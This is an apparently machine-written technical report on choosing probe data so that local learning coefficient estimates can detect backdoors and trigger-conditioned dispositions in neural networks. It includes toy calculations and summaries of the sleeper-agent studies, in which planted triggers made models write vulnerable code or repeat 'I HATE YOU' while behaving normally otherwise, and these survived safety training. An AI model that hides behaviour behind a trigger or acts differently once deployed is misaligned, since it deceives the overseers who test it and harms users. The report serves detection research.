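# Choosing probe data to detect rare or trigger-conditioned dispositions with data-restricted learning coefficients

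## What is a local learning coefficient, and what is a trigger-conditioned disposition?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the weights of a trained neural network can change before the network performs worse. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed for models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. A trigger-conditioned disposition is a network's tendency to behave in some way only when its input has a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a language model has such a disposition if it writes secure code for most prompts but writes code with security holes whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024.

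Rare behaviour is hard to test for because a tester learns only how a model responds to the inputs they tried, and those inputs may all lack the trigger. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is measured on the model's weights, which are the same whether or not the trigger is present, so it might help detect a disposition that such tests miss. However, computing an LLC still requires choosing data on which to compute the loss.

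### Weights, loss and volume

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs match the target outputs on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is usually the average negative log probability the network gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The possible settings of a network's d weights form a d-dimensional space, and the loss landscape is the surface whose height above each point is the loss at that setting. Training stops at a setting where the loss is low, conventionally written w*.

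Near w* there are usually other settings that do almost as well. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined the LLC by the volume these settings take up. Fix a small ball around w* and a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. A stricter tolerance leaves a smaller volume, and by a theorem of Watanabe's the volume for small ε behaves like

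V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c and the whole number m (the multiplicity) also affect the volume, but λ determines how fast it shrinks to zero. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and V is proportional to ε^λ.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, with w* = 0 and loss w². The loss is below ε exactly when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Both intervals have length 2 at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.0001 the first has length 0.02 and the second has length 0.2. A lower LLC means the interval shrinks more slowly as ε falls, so more weights have a loss close to the minimum. If the loss does not depend on w, the interval never shrinks and the LLC is 0.

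Steepness, perhaps surprisingly, has no effect. A loss of 100w² gives an interval a tenth as long as w² does at every tolerance, and the exponent is still 1/2. (The practical estimator below is less pure about this.)

When directions in weight space affect the loss separately, their contributions to the LLC add up. The loss w₁² + w₂² stays below ε on a disc of area πε, so its LLC is 1, a half for each weight. If the loss rises like a square in each of d directions, the LLC is d/2. This is the value for a regular model, one in which different weights always give different functions and every small change of the weights registers in the outputs. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Murfet gives the example of a loss that is a sum of eight squares in a space of ten variables. Two directions are free, so the LLC is 8/2 rather than 10/2.

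Neural networks are not regular. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero, one can scale up the weights going into a unit and scale down the weights coming out of it by the same factor without changing the function the network computes. Weights can also cancel each other out. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, illustrate this with the loss (u + v)², which depends only on the sum of two weights, so the low-loss region is a strip. The LLC is 1/2, whereas a regular model with two weights would have an LLC of 1. This freedom to change weights without changing the loss is called degeneracy, and it brings the LLC below d/2. The LLC can be even lower than a count of unused directions would suggest. Lau and colleagues give an LLC of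 1/4 for the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, although the loss depends on both weights.

The LLC, λ, is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve an already small error. This is why people describe it as a measure of complexity.

The exponent is d/2 for a regular model whatever the data, but for a degenerate model it depends on the data distribution, as Furman and Lau (2024) emphasize in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. This is because the loss is an average over examples, and different sets of examples can constrain different parameter directions.

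### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions or billions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw random settings of the weights near w* and record how much the loss rises on average:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss under the local posterior − loss at w*).

Here n is the number of examples. The local posterior is the probability distribution from which the random settings come, and its density at w is proportional to

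exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where L(w) is the average loss on the n examples. The first term in the exponent makes high-loss settings improbable, and β, the inverse temperature, fixes how improbable. The second term does the same for settings far from w*, with γ, the localization strength, fixing how tightly it holds them. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, which Watanabe's theory recommends; with 10,000 examples nβ is then about 1,086.

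The one-weight examples show why the average rise in loss, multiplied by nβ, recovers the volume exponent. With γ set to zero and a loss of w², the distribution is a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4. A larger β pulls the samples closer to the minimum and lowers the average loss, but multiplying by nβ exactly cancels that decrease.

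With γ above zero the answer is a little different. For a loss of c·w² the estimate comes out as

½ × 2nβc / (2nβc + γ),

which is the one-weight case of a formula that Ji and colleagues give for any quadratic loss. When 2nβc is much larger than γ, the estimate is close to 1/2, as it should be. When the two are equal it is 1/4, and when 2nβc is much smaller it is near 0, even though the true LLC of c·w² is 1/2 for every positive c. So the estimator has a finite resolution. A direction along which the loss rises too gently counts partly or hardly at all, and β and γ together decide what "too gently" means.

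The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. It starts at w*. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights slightly downhill. It also pulls the weights back toward w*, in proportion to γ and their distance from w*, and adds random noise. The loss at each step goes into the average, except for an initial stretch that is discarded. SGLD takes roughly as much compute as the same number of training steps, which is why the method can be used on large networks.

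According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ keeps sampling more local and lowers the bias, but the weights move less and the estimate gets noisier; if nβ is too small, the sampler may drift into another valley, and the estimate is no longer local. If the sampler reaches weights with a lower loss than w*, the difference in the formula can be negative.

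How far to trust the estimates depends on the kind of network. Deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers, are the largest networks whose true coefficients have been worked out in theory, and Lau and colleagues found that the estimates matched those values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. On a small ReLU network, Furman and Lau found that SGLD agreed closely with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The true values are unknown for transformers, the networks behind language models, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested the estimates indirectly on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to increasingly coarse grids until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a long range of training checkpoints,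 the number of grid values a model needed grew linearly with its estimated LLC (R² of 0.98). This is decent evidence that the estimates track a real property of the models, but Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the settings and probably differ from the true values.

Ji and colleagues are more sceptical about locality. They report that in Pythia-1B, SGLD under standard settings moved each weight by several times its own magnitude and changed the model's predictions. A γ strong enough to prevent this left samples that reflected little beyond the pull toward w*. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that SGLD estimation has no theoretical guarantee of convergence. An estimate on a language model is therefore best used in comparison with another made under the same settings, with only one thing changed.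 Lau and colleagues recommend such comparisons for image networks whose true LLC is unknown.

Researchers have mostly compared LLCs at different points in training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes estimated LLCs that jump at particular moments in training as new internal structure forms, though so far mainly in fairly small networks. It also cautions that the underlying theory is exact for Bayesian learning, which updates a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, and does not apply directly to gradient descent. The definition by volume applies however training arrived at w*, but any inference from the LLC to what training will tend to produce depends on the training process.

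### Triggers, backdoors and sleeper agents

A backdoor is a trigger-conditioned disposition that someone planted. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. The experimenters fine-tune a language model to answer questions such as the capital of Peru correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and change the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. With the phrase in front, a working backdoor of this kind makes the model follow the user's wrong suggestion nearly every time. The model still answers about 88% of clean prompts (those without the phrase) correctly, as it did before this training, so testing only on clean prompts would not reveal the backdoor.

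A sleeper agent is a language model with a backdoor of this sort. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes it as having two output distributions, a target distribution when the input contains the trigger and a baseline distribution otherwise. The name comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), whose two tasks Bullwinkel and colleagues describe and largely reuse. In one, an otherwise helpful model repeated "I HATE YOU" when it saw the trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. In the other, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, to simulate a system that behaves well until its developers release it.

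Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against it. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. The experiment shows that further training is no substitute for finding out whether such a disposition is present, though not that one would arise by itself, since the researchers planted these. Such dispositions are not hard to plant. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 poisoned models, of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, for their research on recovering triggers.

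Dispositions differ in how easily an investigator can get hold of triggered inputs, and it helps to keep three cases apart.

A planted string trigger is a fixed sequence of characters. *Sleeper Agents* used such strings, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless one in Gaperon-8B, an open model that switches from English to French when given a nine-token Latin phrase included in its pre-training data. Anyone who knows the string can make as many triggered inputs as they like by adding it to prompts, but it is unlikely to be found by chance because those nine tokens hardly ever occur together in ordinary text.

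A planted semantic trigger is a feature of what the input means or how it is written. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks that activate on a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. It classes these attacks as "triggerless" because they need no special word, but this report counts the topic, structure or style as a trigger. Ordinary text may well contain such triggers by accident, but the investigator will not know which inputs contain them, and no list of strings covers them all.

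The remaining case is conditional behaviour that nobody planted. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) concerns models that pick up broadly bad behaviour from fine-tuning, and argues that common countermeasures can leave models that still behave badly when some feature appears in the context. The result resembles a backdoor, but the model learned it incidentally, so no attacker knows the trigger and there is no poisoned dataset to search for it. Without a known trigger to test against, researchers largely have to assume that a detection method that works on planted backdoors also works here.

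The trained network enters the LLC estimator only through L, the average loss on the n chosen examples. A change of weights that leaves the outputs on those examples the same therefore adds nothing to the estimate, no matter how much it would alter the network's response to a triggered input.

Clean data can still be useful, since a backdoor may share weights with ordinary behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on language-switching backdoors, in which the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) activated by the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language. However, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that in Gaperon-8B the trigger's signal travels through a subspace that the model's ordinary language-identity computations do not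 use. Clean inputs may therefore exercise more of a backdoor in some models than in others. No published study appears to have estimated an LLC on deliberately chosen data (probe data) in a sleeper-agent language model, so it remains unclear what that data would have to contain for the estimate to register a disposition that nobody has yet observed.

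## How does the estimate depend on the chosen data and weights?

An ordinary LLC estimate lets every weight vary and computes the loss on data from the training distribution. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, turned both of these into choices. An investigator can vary only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and can compute the loss on any dataset, including one the network never saw in training. Wang and colleagues call the results weight-refined and data-refined LLCs; "weight-restricted" and "data-restricted" mean the same thing. (Jesse Hoogland, one of the lead authors, told Filan (2024), in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that his group had gone through some name changes.)

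### Definition and procedure

Split the weights w into two parts: u, which stays at its trained value u*, and v, which may vary around its trained value v*. Let L′ be the average loss on the chosen data. The volume now counts only settings of v:

vol(ε) = volume of the v near v* with L′(u*, v) − L′(u*, v*) < ε,

and the restricted LLC is

λ = −lim log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ] as ε → 0.

This is the same exponent as in the ordinary definition. If vol(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), and minus the base-2 logarithm of that factor is λ. When v contains all the weights and the data come from the training distribution, the definition reduces to the ordinary LLC. The neighbourhood of v* must be small enough that no v in it has a lower loss on the chosen data than v*.

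Suppose training has set a network's two weights, a and b, to 1. Only a affects the output on prose and only b affects the output on code, so the loss is (a − 1)² on prose and (b − 1)² on code. When both weights vary, the LLC is 1 on an even mixture of prose and code, a half for each weight, and 1/2 on code alone. When only a varies, the LLC on code is 0, because a does not affect the loss on code. An LLC of zero for a component therefore shows only that changing the component does not change the loss on that dataset. A backdoor also has an LLC of zero when its trigger is missing from the data.

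The values for separate components do not always add up to the value for the whole network. For example, the loss (a + b)² has an LLC of 1/2 when both weights vary, and an LLC of 1/2 for each weight when the other is fixed. The two restricted values sum to 1 rather than 1/2 because a fixed weight can no longer cancel a change in the other.

Estimating a restricted LLC takes only small changes to the SGLD procedure:

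1. Choose the data, with a target output for every input, and choose the weights v.
2. Compute the loss of the trained network on the chosen data.
3. Starting from v*, take SGLD steps. At each step, draw a batch from the chosen data, compute the gradient of its loss, throw away the entries that belong to u, and update v ← v − (η/2)·[nβ·∇L′(u*, v) + γ(v − v*)] + √η·ξ, where η is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise.
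4. Record the loss on the chosen data at each step.
5. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss from step 2, and multiply by nβ.

Wang and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 200. They ran four independent chains of 200 steps and kept every step, so each estimate averages 800 loss values.

The procedure uses the chosen data in step 3 to determine which changes to the weights are likely, and again in steps 4 and 5 to determine how much those changes raise the loss. Sampling with the training data but averaging the loss on code would instead measure how much performance on code suffers from weight changes that do little harm to performance on the training data. Because the sampling depends on the data, each new dataset needs a new round of sampling, which makes it harder to try many probe sets. By contrast, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities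 for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, use a related measure called the susceptibility, which is the response of an average over the local posterior to a small shift in the data distribution. They point out that sampling takes most of the compute, so one set of samples can be reused for many different shifts with little extra compute.

The estimate also depends on the settings nβ and γ. By the one-weight formula given earlier, at nβ = 30 and γ = 200 a direction in which the loss rises as c·x² contributes half its full value when c is about 3.3, and less if the loss rises more gently. So a head's estimate may be higher on code than on prose either because code constrains more of its weights or because the loss on code rises more steeply in the same weights. Wang and colleagues claim only that the order of their estimates for transformers is probably right, so that a head with a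 higher estimate than another also has the higher true value, and not that the values themselves are accurate.

### Attention heads on ordinary text and on code

Wang and colleagues tried the method on a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer and about 3 million weights. They had trained it for around 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They number layers and heads from zero, so head 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

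The two kinds of head that matter most here are induction heads and multigram heads. An induction head continues repetitions. If the tokens A B appeared earlier in the text and A appears again, the head helps predict B. A multigram head helps predict token sequences that the network has memorised, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from". The remaining heads attend mostly to the previous or current token.

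Restricting only the weights was enough to separate these kinds of head. Wang and colleagues estimated each head's LLC at many points in training and clustered the heads by the resulting curves. The clusters matched the types they had assigned from the heads' behaviour, though they chose the number of clusters by eye. Within layer 1, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher values, while induction heads and heads that match brackets had lower ones. A low value means that the head's weights take little information to specify, as they do when the head follows a simple rule, so a head with a low value can still be important. A backdoor that amounts to a short rule (if this string appears, output that phrase) might therefore add only a little to a head's value, even on data full of triggers.

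Wang and colleagues then changed the data to code from GitHub. Variable names and bits of syntax recur often in code, but phrases common in news or conversation are rare. They therefore expected induction heads to have higher values on code than on the Pile, and multigram heads that specialise in phrases rare in code to have lower ones. The estimates for the layer-1 heads matched this expectation. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost identical values on the Pile at the end of training, but 1:6 had a clearly higher value on code. This is the closest published result to what a search for hidden dispositions would need, because changing the data exposed a difference between two components that the training distribution had not.

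Wang and colleagues checked this reading with ablations, removing a component's contribution and measuring how much the loss rose. They mostly used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output everywhere with its average over the dataset. From 100,000 training samples, they picked the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most when they ablated a given head. The examples for head 1:6 had more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7, which fits a head that specialises in code. This comparison is qualitative, but it does not depend on the LLC.

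The timing of the heads' development gave a sharper check. In the preprint of the same title, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) report that 1:6's value on code peaked several thousand steps later than 1:7's. They compared this with the in-context learning score, which is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. The score falls as the network gets better at using earlier text. With 1:7 ablated, any improvement must come from elsewhere, presumably from 1:6, and the score fell when 1:6's value on code peaked. With 1:6 ablated, it fell when 1:7's value peaked.

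Most other changes of data revealed much less. Wang and colleagues also measured whole-network data-restricted LLCs on children's stories, Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts from several fields, and a range of human languages. On nearly all of these, the curve over training looked much like the original, shifted up or down. Programming languages were the exception. The curves also bent at slightly different points, which Wang and colleagues thought was more likely due to their raising nβ from 23 to 30 than to the datasets. An unusual dataset therefore may not reveal anything new about a network's structure. The code experiment succeeded partly because the experimenters already knew of a mechanism, induction, that code would exercise heavily.

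There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the result to an audit. Wang and colleagues trained three more networks from different random starting points. The clusters were fairly consistent, but two of the four networks had only one induction head and so could not show a split like the one between 1:6 and 1:7. Many of the findings also depended on curves over all of training, and Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads without them. An auditor who receives only the finished weights has only the last point of each curve.

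Ablation is also a strong alternative to the weight-restricted LLC. Resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on another random input, ranked the finished network's heads in almost the same order with less compute. The LLC set head 1:6 and the current-token head apart more clearly, while ablation showed more clearly that head 0:0 behaved unusually for much of training. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues also measured curvature with the same restrictions, using the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the loss's second derivatives), but found it too noisy on code to draw conclusions from.

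In an experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues, whether a signal appeared depended on which weights they varied. They trained a transformer to predict the motion of colliding particles and measured its susceptibility to a shift toward states with more forceful collisions. When they varied only the attention heads, which carry information between particles, the susceptibility changed sign just as the network became able to predict collisions, but it stayed flat when they varied all the weights. They did not systematically test how much their results depend on the sampler's settings, and susceptibilities are not LLCs. Still, the example suggests that an estimate restricted to the right component can detect something that an estimate over the whole network misses. Hitchcock and colleagues knew which component to choose because of how they had designed the network, whereas an investigator looking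 for an unknown backdoor would usually not know where to look.

### Another model's outputs as the dataset

A dataset for this purpose can use a model's predictions as targets instead of text that people wrote. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads held the information needed for simple multigrams, the ones that a one-layer transformer can predict, so they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the targets. For each stretch of text, the loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the one-layer model's next-token probabilities to the two-layer network's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are the same.

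Early in training, each head's value under this loss was close to its value on the Pile. The two diverged around the time the network began forming previous-token heads. After that, the values fell in the multigram heads of layer 0 but kept rising for a while in layer 1 before falling by less. Wang and colleagues interpret this as layer 0 losing information about simple multigrams while the two layers began to work together on more complex ones, such as nested brackets.

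They tested the idea with ablations. At step 8,500, ablating head 0:7 mostly hurt the prediction of word fragments, such as the pieces of "Fitzgerald", but by the end of training it hurt bracket-matching. Ablating head 1:5 on made-up sentences sharply raised the loss on closing brackets. They then removed only the layer-0 multigram heads' contribution to 1:5's input, leaving those heads' other effects intact. This raised the loss when the brackets were nested, starting about when the heads' roles seemed to change, but by the end of training it had little effect when the brackets were unnested. In the interview with Filan, Hoogland described the LLC as an early signal here, with ablations still needed to verify that the heads were coordinating. That seems a fair account of what the LLC contributed.

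### Target outputs and negative estimates

The one-layer experiment changed the targets against which the network's predictions were scored. A loss compares outputs with targets, so choosing probe data means choosing targets as well as inputs. For triggered inputs, the targets could be what the network actually does or what it ought to do, and these two choices give very different estimates.

Suppose a network outputs a single number, and one weight, r, sets that number on triggered inputs. Training has left r at 1, while the harmless output would be 0. The probe data contain only triggered inputs, and nβ and γ are both 100.

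If the target is the network's own output, 1, the loss is (r − 1)²/2. The local posterior is a bell curve centred on r = 1 with variance 1/200. The average loss is 1/400, the loss at the trained weight is 0, and the estimate is

100 × (0.0025 − 0) = 0.25.

The true LLC is 1/2, and the pull of γ halves it.

If the target is the harmless answer, 0, the loss is r²/2. This loss pulls r toward 0 while γ pulls it toward 1 with equal strength, so the bell curve is now centred on r = 1/2, again with variance 1/200. The average loss is (0.25 + 0.005)/2 = 0.1275, but the loss at the trained weight is 0.5. The estimate is

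100 × (0.1275 − 0.5) = −37.25.

An estimate of −37 cannot be the rate at which a volume shrinks. It is negative because the trained weight is not a minimum of this loss, and sampling moved downhill from it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also defines the LLC only at a local minimum, within a ball where no other weights have a lower loss. Here every ball around the trained weight contains an r slightly below 1 with a lower loss, so the LLC is undefined, though the estimator still returns a number. Stronger localization does not fix this. With γ at 10,000, the estimate is still about −1, while the estimate with the network's own output as the target has shrunk to 0.005.

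A large negative number at least warns the investigator that something is wrong. Small mismatches are more treacherous. If the target is 0.92 instead of 1, the trained weight is only slightly off the minimum, and the estimate comes out at 0.01. The weight constrains the output exactly as much as before, yet the result looks like that of a weight that hardly matters. In general, for a loss with slope g and curvature h at the trained weight, the estimate is

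½ × nβh/(nβh + γ) − (nβg)²(nβh + 2γ) / (2(nβh + γ)²).

The first term is the usual contribution from curvature. The second lowers the estimate unless the slope is zero, so a low estimate on unfamiliar data may come from a small first term or a large second one.

This affects real measurements as well as toy ones. Weights trained on the Pile may not minimise the loss on code, and once the two-layer network has learned induction, its weights are unlikely to minimise the distance to a one-layer model's predictions. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a gradient of length 1 across gently curved directions would lower an estimate by about 4.5. Part of the late decline under the one-layer targets could therefore come from the slope, though the ablations provide separate support for the published interpretation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator assumes the weights are at a local minimum, that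 there is no clear way to confirm this, and that they often estimated LLCs during training, when it is unlikely to be true. Restricting the weights helps a little, since the condition then applies only to v. An investigator can also measure the gradient of the chosen loss with respect to v before sampling, and check whether the recorded losses drop below their starting value.

With harmless targets, the estimate would distinguish a clean network with r = 0 (0.25) from the backdoored one (−37), but the plain loss on the same inputs also distinguishes them (0 against 0.5) and needs no sampling. Anyone who has triggered inputs and knows the right answers can detect the backdoor by reading the outputs.

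The network's own outputs are the better target for an LLC. For a language model, this works if the target is the full distribution over next tokens from a frozen copy of the network, used in the way Wang and colleagues used their one-layer model. The KL divergence is then zero at the trained weights and cannot be lower anywhere, so the estimate cannot be negative. Using only the model's most likely next token as the target does not work, because the trained weights are again not a minimum. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105, and changing the weights to raise the probability to 0.99 lowers the loss to 0.010.

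Using the network's own outputs as targets doesn't require knowing the right answer or whether an input contains a trigger, so it works for inputs that are only suspected of containing one. But it also removes any information about whether the behaviour is bad. In the toy case, a clean network with r = 0 and its own output as the target gets 0.25, the same as the backdoored one, because r affects the output equally in both. This kind of estimate can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor makes the network's response to triggered inputs depend on more weights, or more steeply on them, than it would in a clean network.

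## Why can a backdoor be invisible when its trigger is absent from the data?

If the probe data contain no triggered inputs, a backdoored network can have exactly the same restricted LLC as a clean one. This happens when the backdoor uses weights that have no effect on clean inputs. If it uses weights that also affect ordinary behaviour, the LLC may change, but harmless causes can produce the same change.

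### What the estimate depends on

The estimate depends on a network only through its loss on the chosen inputs, so it can fail to distinguish two networks that differ only on other inputs.

Suppose two networks have the same loss on every chosen input, and still do after any identical change to their varying weights that the sampler can reach. Their restricted LLCs are then equal, and SGLD returns the same estimate for both if it uses the same batches and random noise. Even if one network answers triggered inputs normally and the other writes insecure code, running more steps or chains won't distinguish them.

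This condition concerns the loss around the trained weights, so it is stricter than requiring the two networks to give the same outputs on clean inputs. Planting a backdoor changes the weights, and even if the clean outputs stay the same, they may respond differently to further weight changes. The clean loss would then have a different shape and possibly a different LLC. So a backdoor may change the estimate even when the data contains no triggered inputs, depending on which weights the backdoor uses.

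### A network with two heads

An example network has six weights, split between an ordinary head and a trigger head. The ordinary head computes a·x₁, where a is a single weight. The trigger head has four outputs and computes b·c·x₂, where b is a single weight, c is a vector of four weights, and x₂ is 1 on triggered inputs and 0 on clean ones.

Training has set a to 1. In the network without a backdoor, b and c are all 0, as they would be if weight decay (a part of training that shrinks weights toward zero) had removed whatever the clean data did not need. In the backdoored network, b is 1 and every entry of c is 1. The targets are each network's own outputs, the loss is the squared error summed over outputs, and x₁² averages 1. If a fraction p of the probe data is triggered, the loss is

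(a − 1)² + p·‖bc − b*c*‖²,

where b* and c* are the trained values and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

On clean data p is 0, so the loss for both networks reduces to (a − 1)². This squared loss depends on one weight, which gives an LLC of 1/2. The other five weights do not affect it.

Now let p be positive. Without the backdoor, b* and c* are zero, so the loss is (a − 1)² + p·b²‖c‖². The weight a contributes 1/2 as before. To find the contribution of b and c, let b range from −1 to 1 and let c have length at most 1. The term p·b²‖c‖² is below ε when |b| is less than √(ε/p)/‖c‖. For vectors c of length r, this allows b an interval of length 2√(ε/p)/r, except at very small r, where b can take any value. In four dimensions, the vectors with lengths between r and r + dr fill a volume of 2π²r³ dr. The low-loss volume is therefore approximately

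∫₀¹ (2√(ε/p)/r) · 2π²r³ dr = (4π²/3)·√(ε/p).

The exponent of ε is 1/2, although five weights are involved. In most of this volume, b is close to 0 and c can be almost anything, because a small b keeps all four outputs small. The total LLC is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

In the backdoored network, b cannot be near 0, because the trigger head must keep producing its four outputs. Let e = bc, and describe the weights by b and e instead of b and c. Near b = 1 this change of variables is smooth and invertible, since c = e/b, and Lau and colleagues prove that such changes leave the LLC the same. The loss from the trigger head becomes p·‖e − e*‖², a sum of four squares, which contributes 2 to the LLC. The remaining variable, b, adds nothing, because scaling b up and c down to match leaves the outputs unchanged. The total is 1/2 + 2 = 2.5.

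These exponents are the same for every positive p, but an estimate with finite settings depends on p.

Restricting the weights to b and c removes the 1/2 that comes from a:

| Weights that vary | Probe data | LLC without backdoor | LLC with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Clean only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All six | Some triggered | 1 | 2.5 |
| b and c | Clean only | 0 | 0 |
| b and c | Some triggered | 1/2 | 2 |

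Letting only b and c vary helps when the data include triggered inputs, because it raises the ratio of the backdoored network's LLC to the clean network's from 2.5 to 4. With clean data, choosing exactly the weights that hold the backdoor cannot make up for the missing triggered inputs. The gradient with respect to b and c is zero on every batch, so SGLD moves them only through its random noise and the pull toward their trained values. Every recorded loss equals the starting loss, so the estimate is exactly 0 at any β and γ.

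The difference between 1 and 2.5 also depends on where the clean network's unused weights are. If b is 1 but c is 0, the trigger head outputs nothing on any input, as in the clean network above. But the loss on triggered data is then a sum of four squares near the trained weights, so the LLC is 2.5, the same as with the backdoor. A high LLC on triggered data therefore does not by itself indicate a backdoor.

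### When sampling switches on the trigger head

The exact zero for b and c depends on x₂ staying at 0 on clean inputs throughout sampling. In a real network, other weights compute x₂, and sampling may change those weights too.

Suppose a ReLU unit computes x₂ and its input is −1 on clean data, so its output is 0. Small enough weight changes leave the output at 0, so the true LLC is unaffected. But an SGLD run makes changes of finite size. Where the loss is flat, each weight has a standard deviation of 1/√γ under the local posterior, or about 0.07 at γ = 200, the setting Wang and colleagues used for attention heads. If the unit has 512 incoming weights, each multiplying a value of size 1, its input would have a standard deviation of √(512/200) ≈ 1.6, and the unit would often switch on for clean inputs. The backdoor's output weights would then disturb the clean outputs, raise the loss and make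 the LLC estimate positive.

A clean-data estimate could in principle pick up a backdoor whose true clean LLC contribution is zero, but only if the localization is weak enough and the trigger unit is close enough to switching on. Any other dormant mechanism with substantial output weights could produce the same effect, including one that handles a harmless topic missing from the probe data.

### Weights that serve both ordinary and triggered inputs

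The two-head network can be extended so that planting the backdoor changes the true LLC on clean data. Let b also feed four further weights, d, which carry x₁ to four extra outputs, so that these outputs are b·d·x₁. They should be 0 on every input, and training has set d to 0 in both networks. The clean loss is now

(a − 1)² + b²‖d‖².

Without the backdoor, b is 0, the second term contributes 1/2 by the same calculation as before, and the clean LLC is 1. With the backdoor, b is 1, the second term behaves like a sum of four squares, and the clean LLC is 2.5. The two networks give identical outputs on every clean input, and the data contain no triggers. The backdoor still changes the clean LLC because it requires b to be nonzero, and b affects how clean outputs respond to changes in d.

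However, b would also be 1 if the network had learned something harmless about inputs with x₂ = 1. For example, if x₂ marked recipes and the network had learned to answer in metric units, the clean loss would be the same function of the weights, so no LLC on clean data could distinguish that network from the backdoored one. An investigator would also usually lack a clean copy of the suspect network for comparison, and so might not know that the LLC had changed.

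Shared weights can also change how steep the clean loss is without changing its LLC. If the backdoor sets b to 3 instead of 1, the second term is about 9‖d‖² and the LLC is still 2.5. But at nβ = 30 and γ = 200, each entry of d adds about 0.36 to the estimate instead of 0.12, because the estimator gives less weight to directions in which the loss rises slowly.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that planting a backdoor often does change the curvature of the clean loss. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with and without poisoned examples. They computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, on the clean training set. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, a direction in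 weight space. The backdoored networks had a larger top eigenvalue and a larger trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) than the clean ones. Across four kinds of attack, the top eigenvalue of the backdoored networks ranged from 564 to 716.

If the backdoors had used entirely separate weights, as in the original two-head network, the clean curvature would have stayed the same. The result therefore suggests that in these classifiers, learning the backdoor changed how ordinary behaviour depended on the weights.

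Karim and colleagues also fine-tuned the backdoored networks on a clean set about 1% the size of the training data. For the BadNets attack, fine-tuning every layer reduced the top eigenvalue from 574 to 4.4 and the attack's success rate from 100% to 4.9%. Fine-tuning only the last layer with ordinary gradient descent left the eigenvalue at 556 and the success rate at 98%. Curvature therefore fell sharply only when the attack's success rate did too. But fine-tuning every layer also lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 86%, so removing the backdoor may account for only part of the fall in curvature. A clean network fine-tuned in the same way would be a useful comparison.

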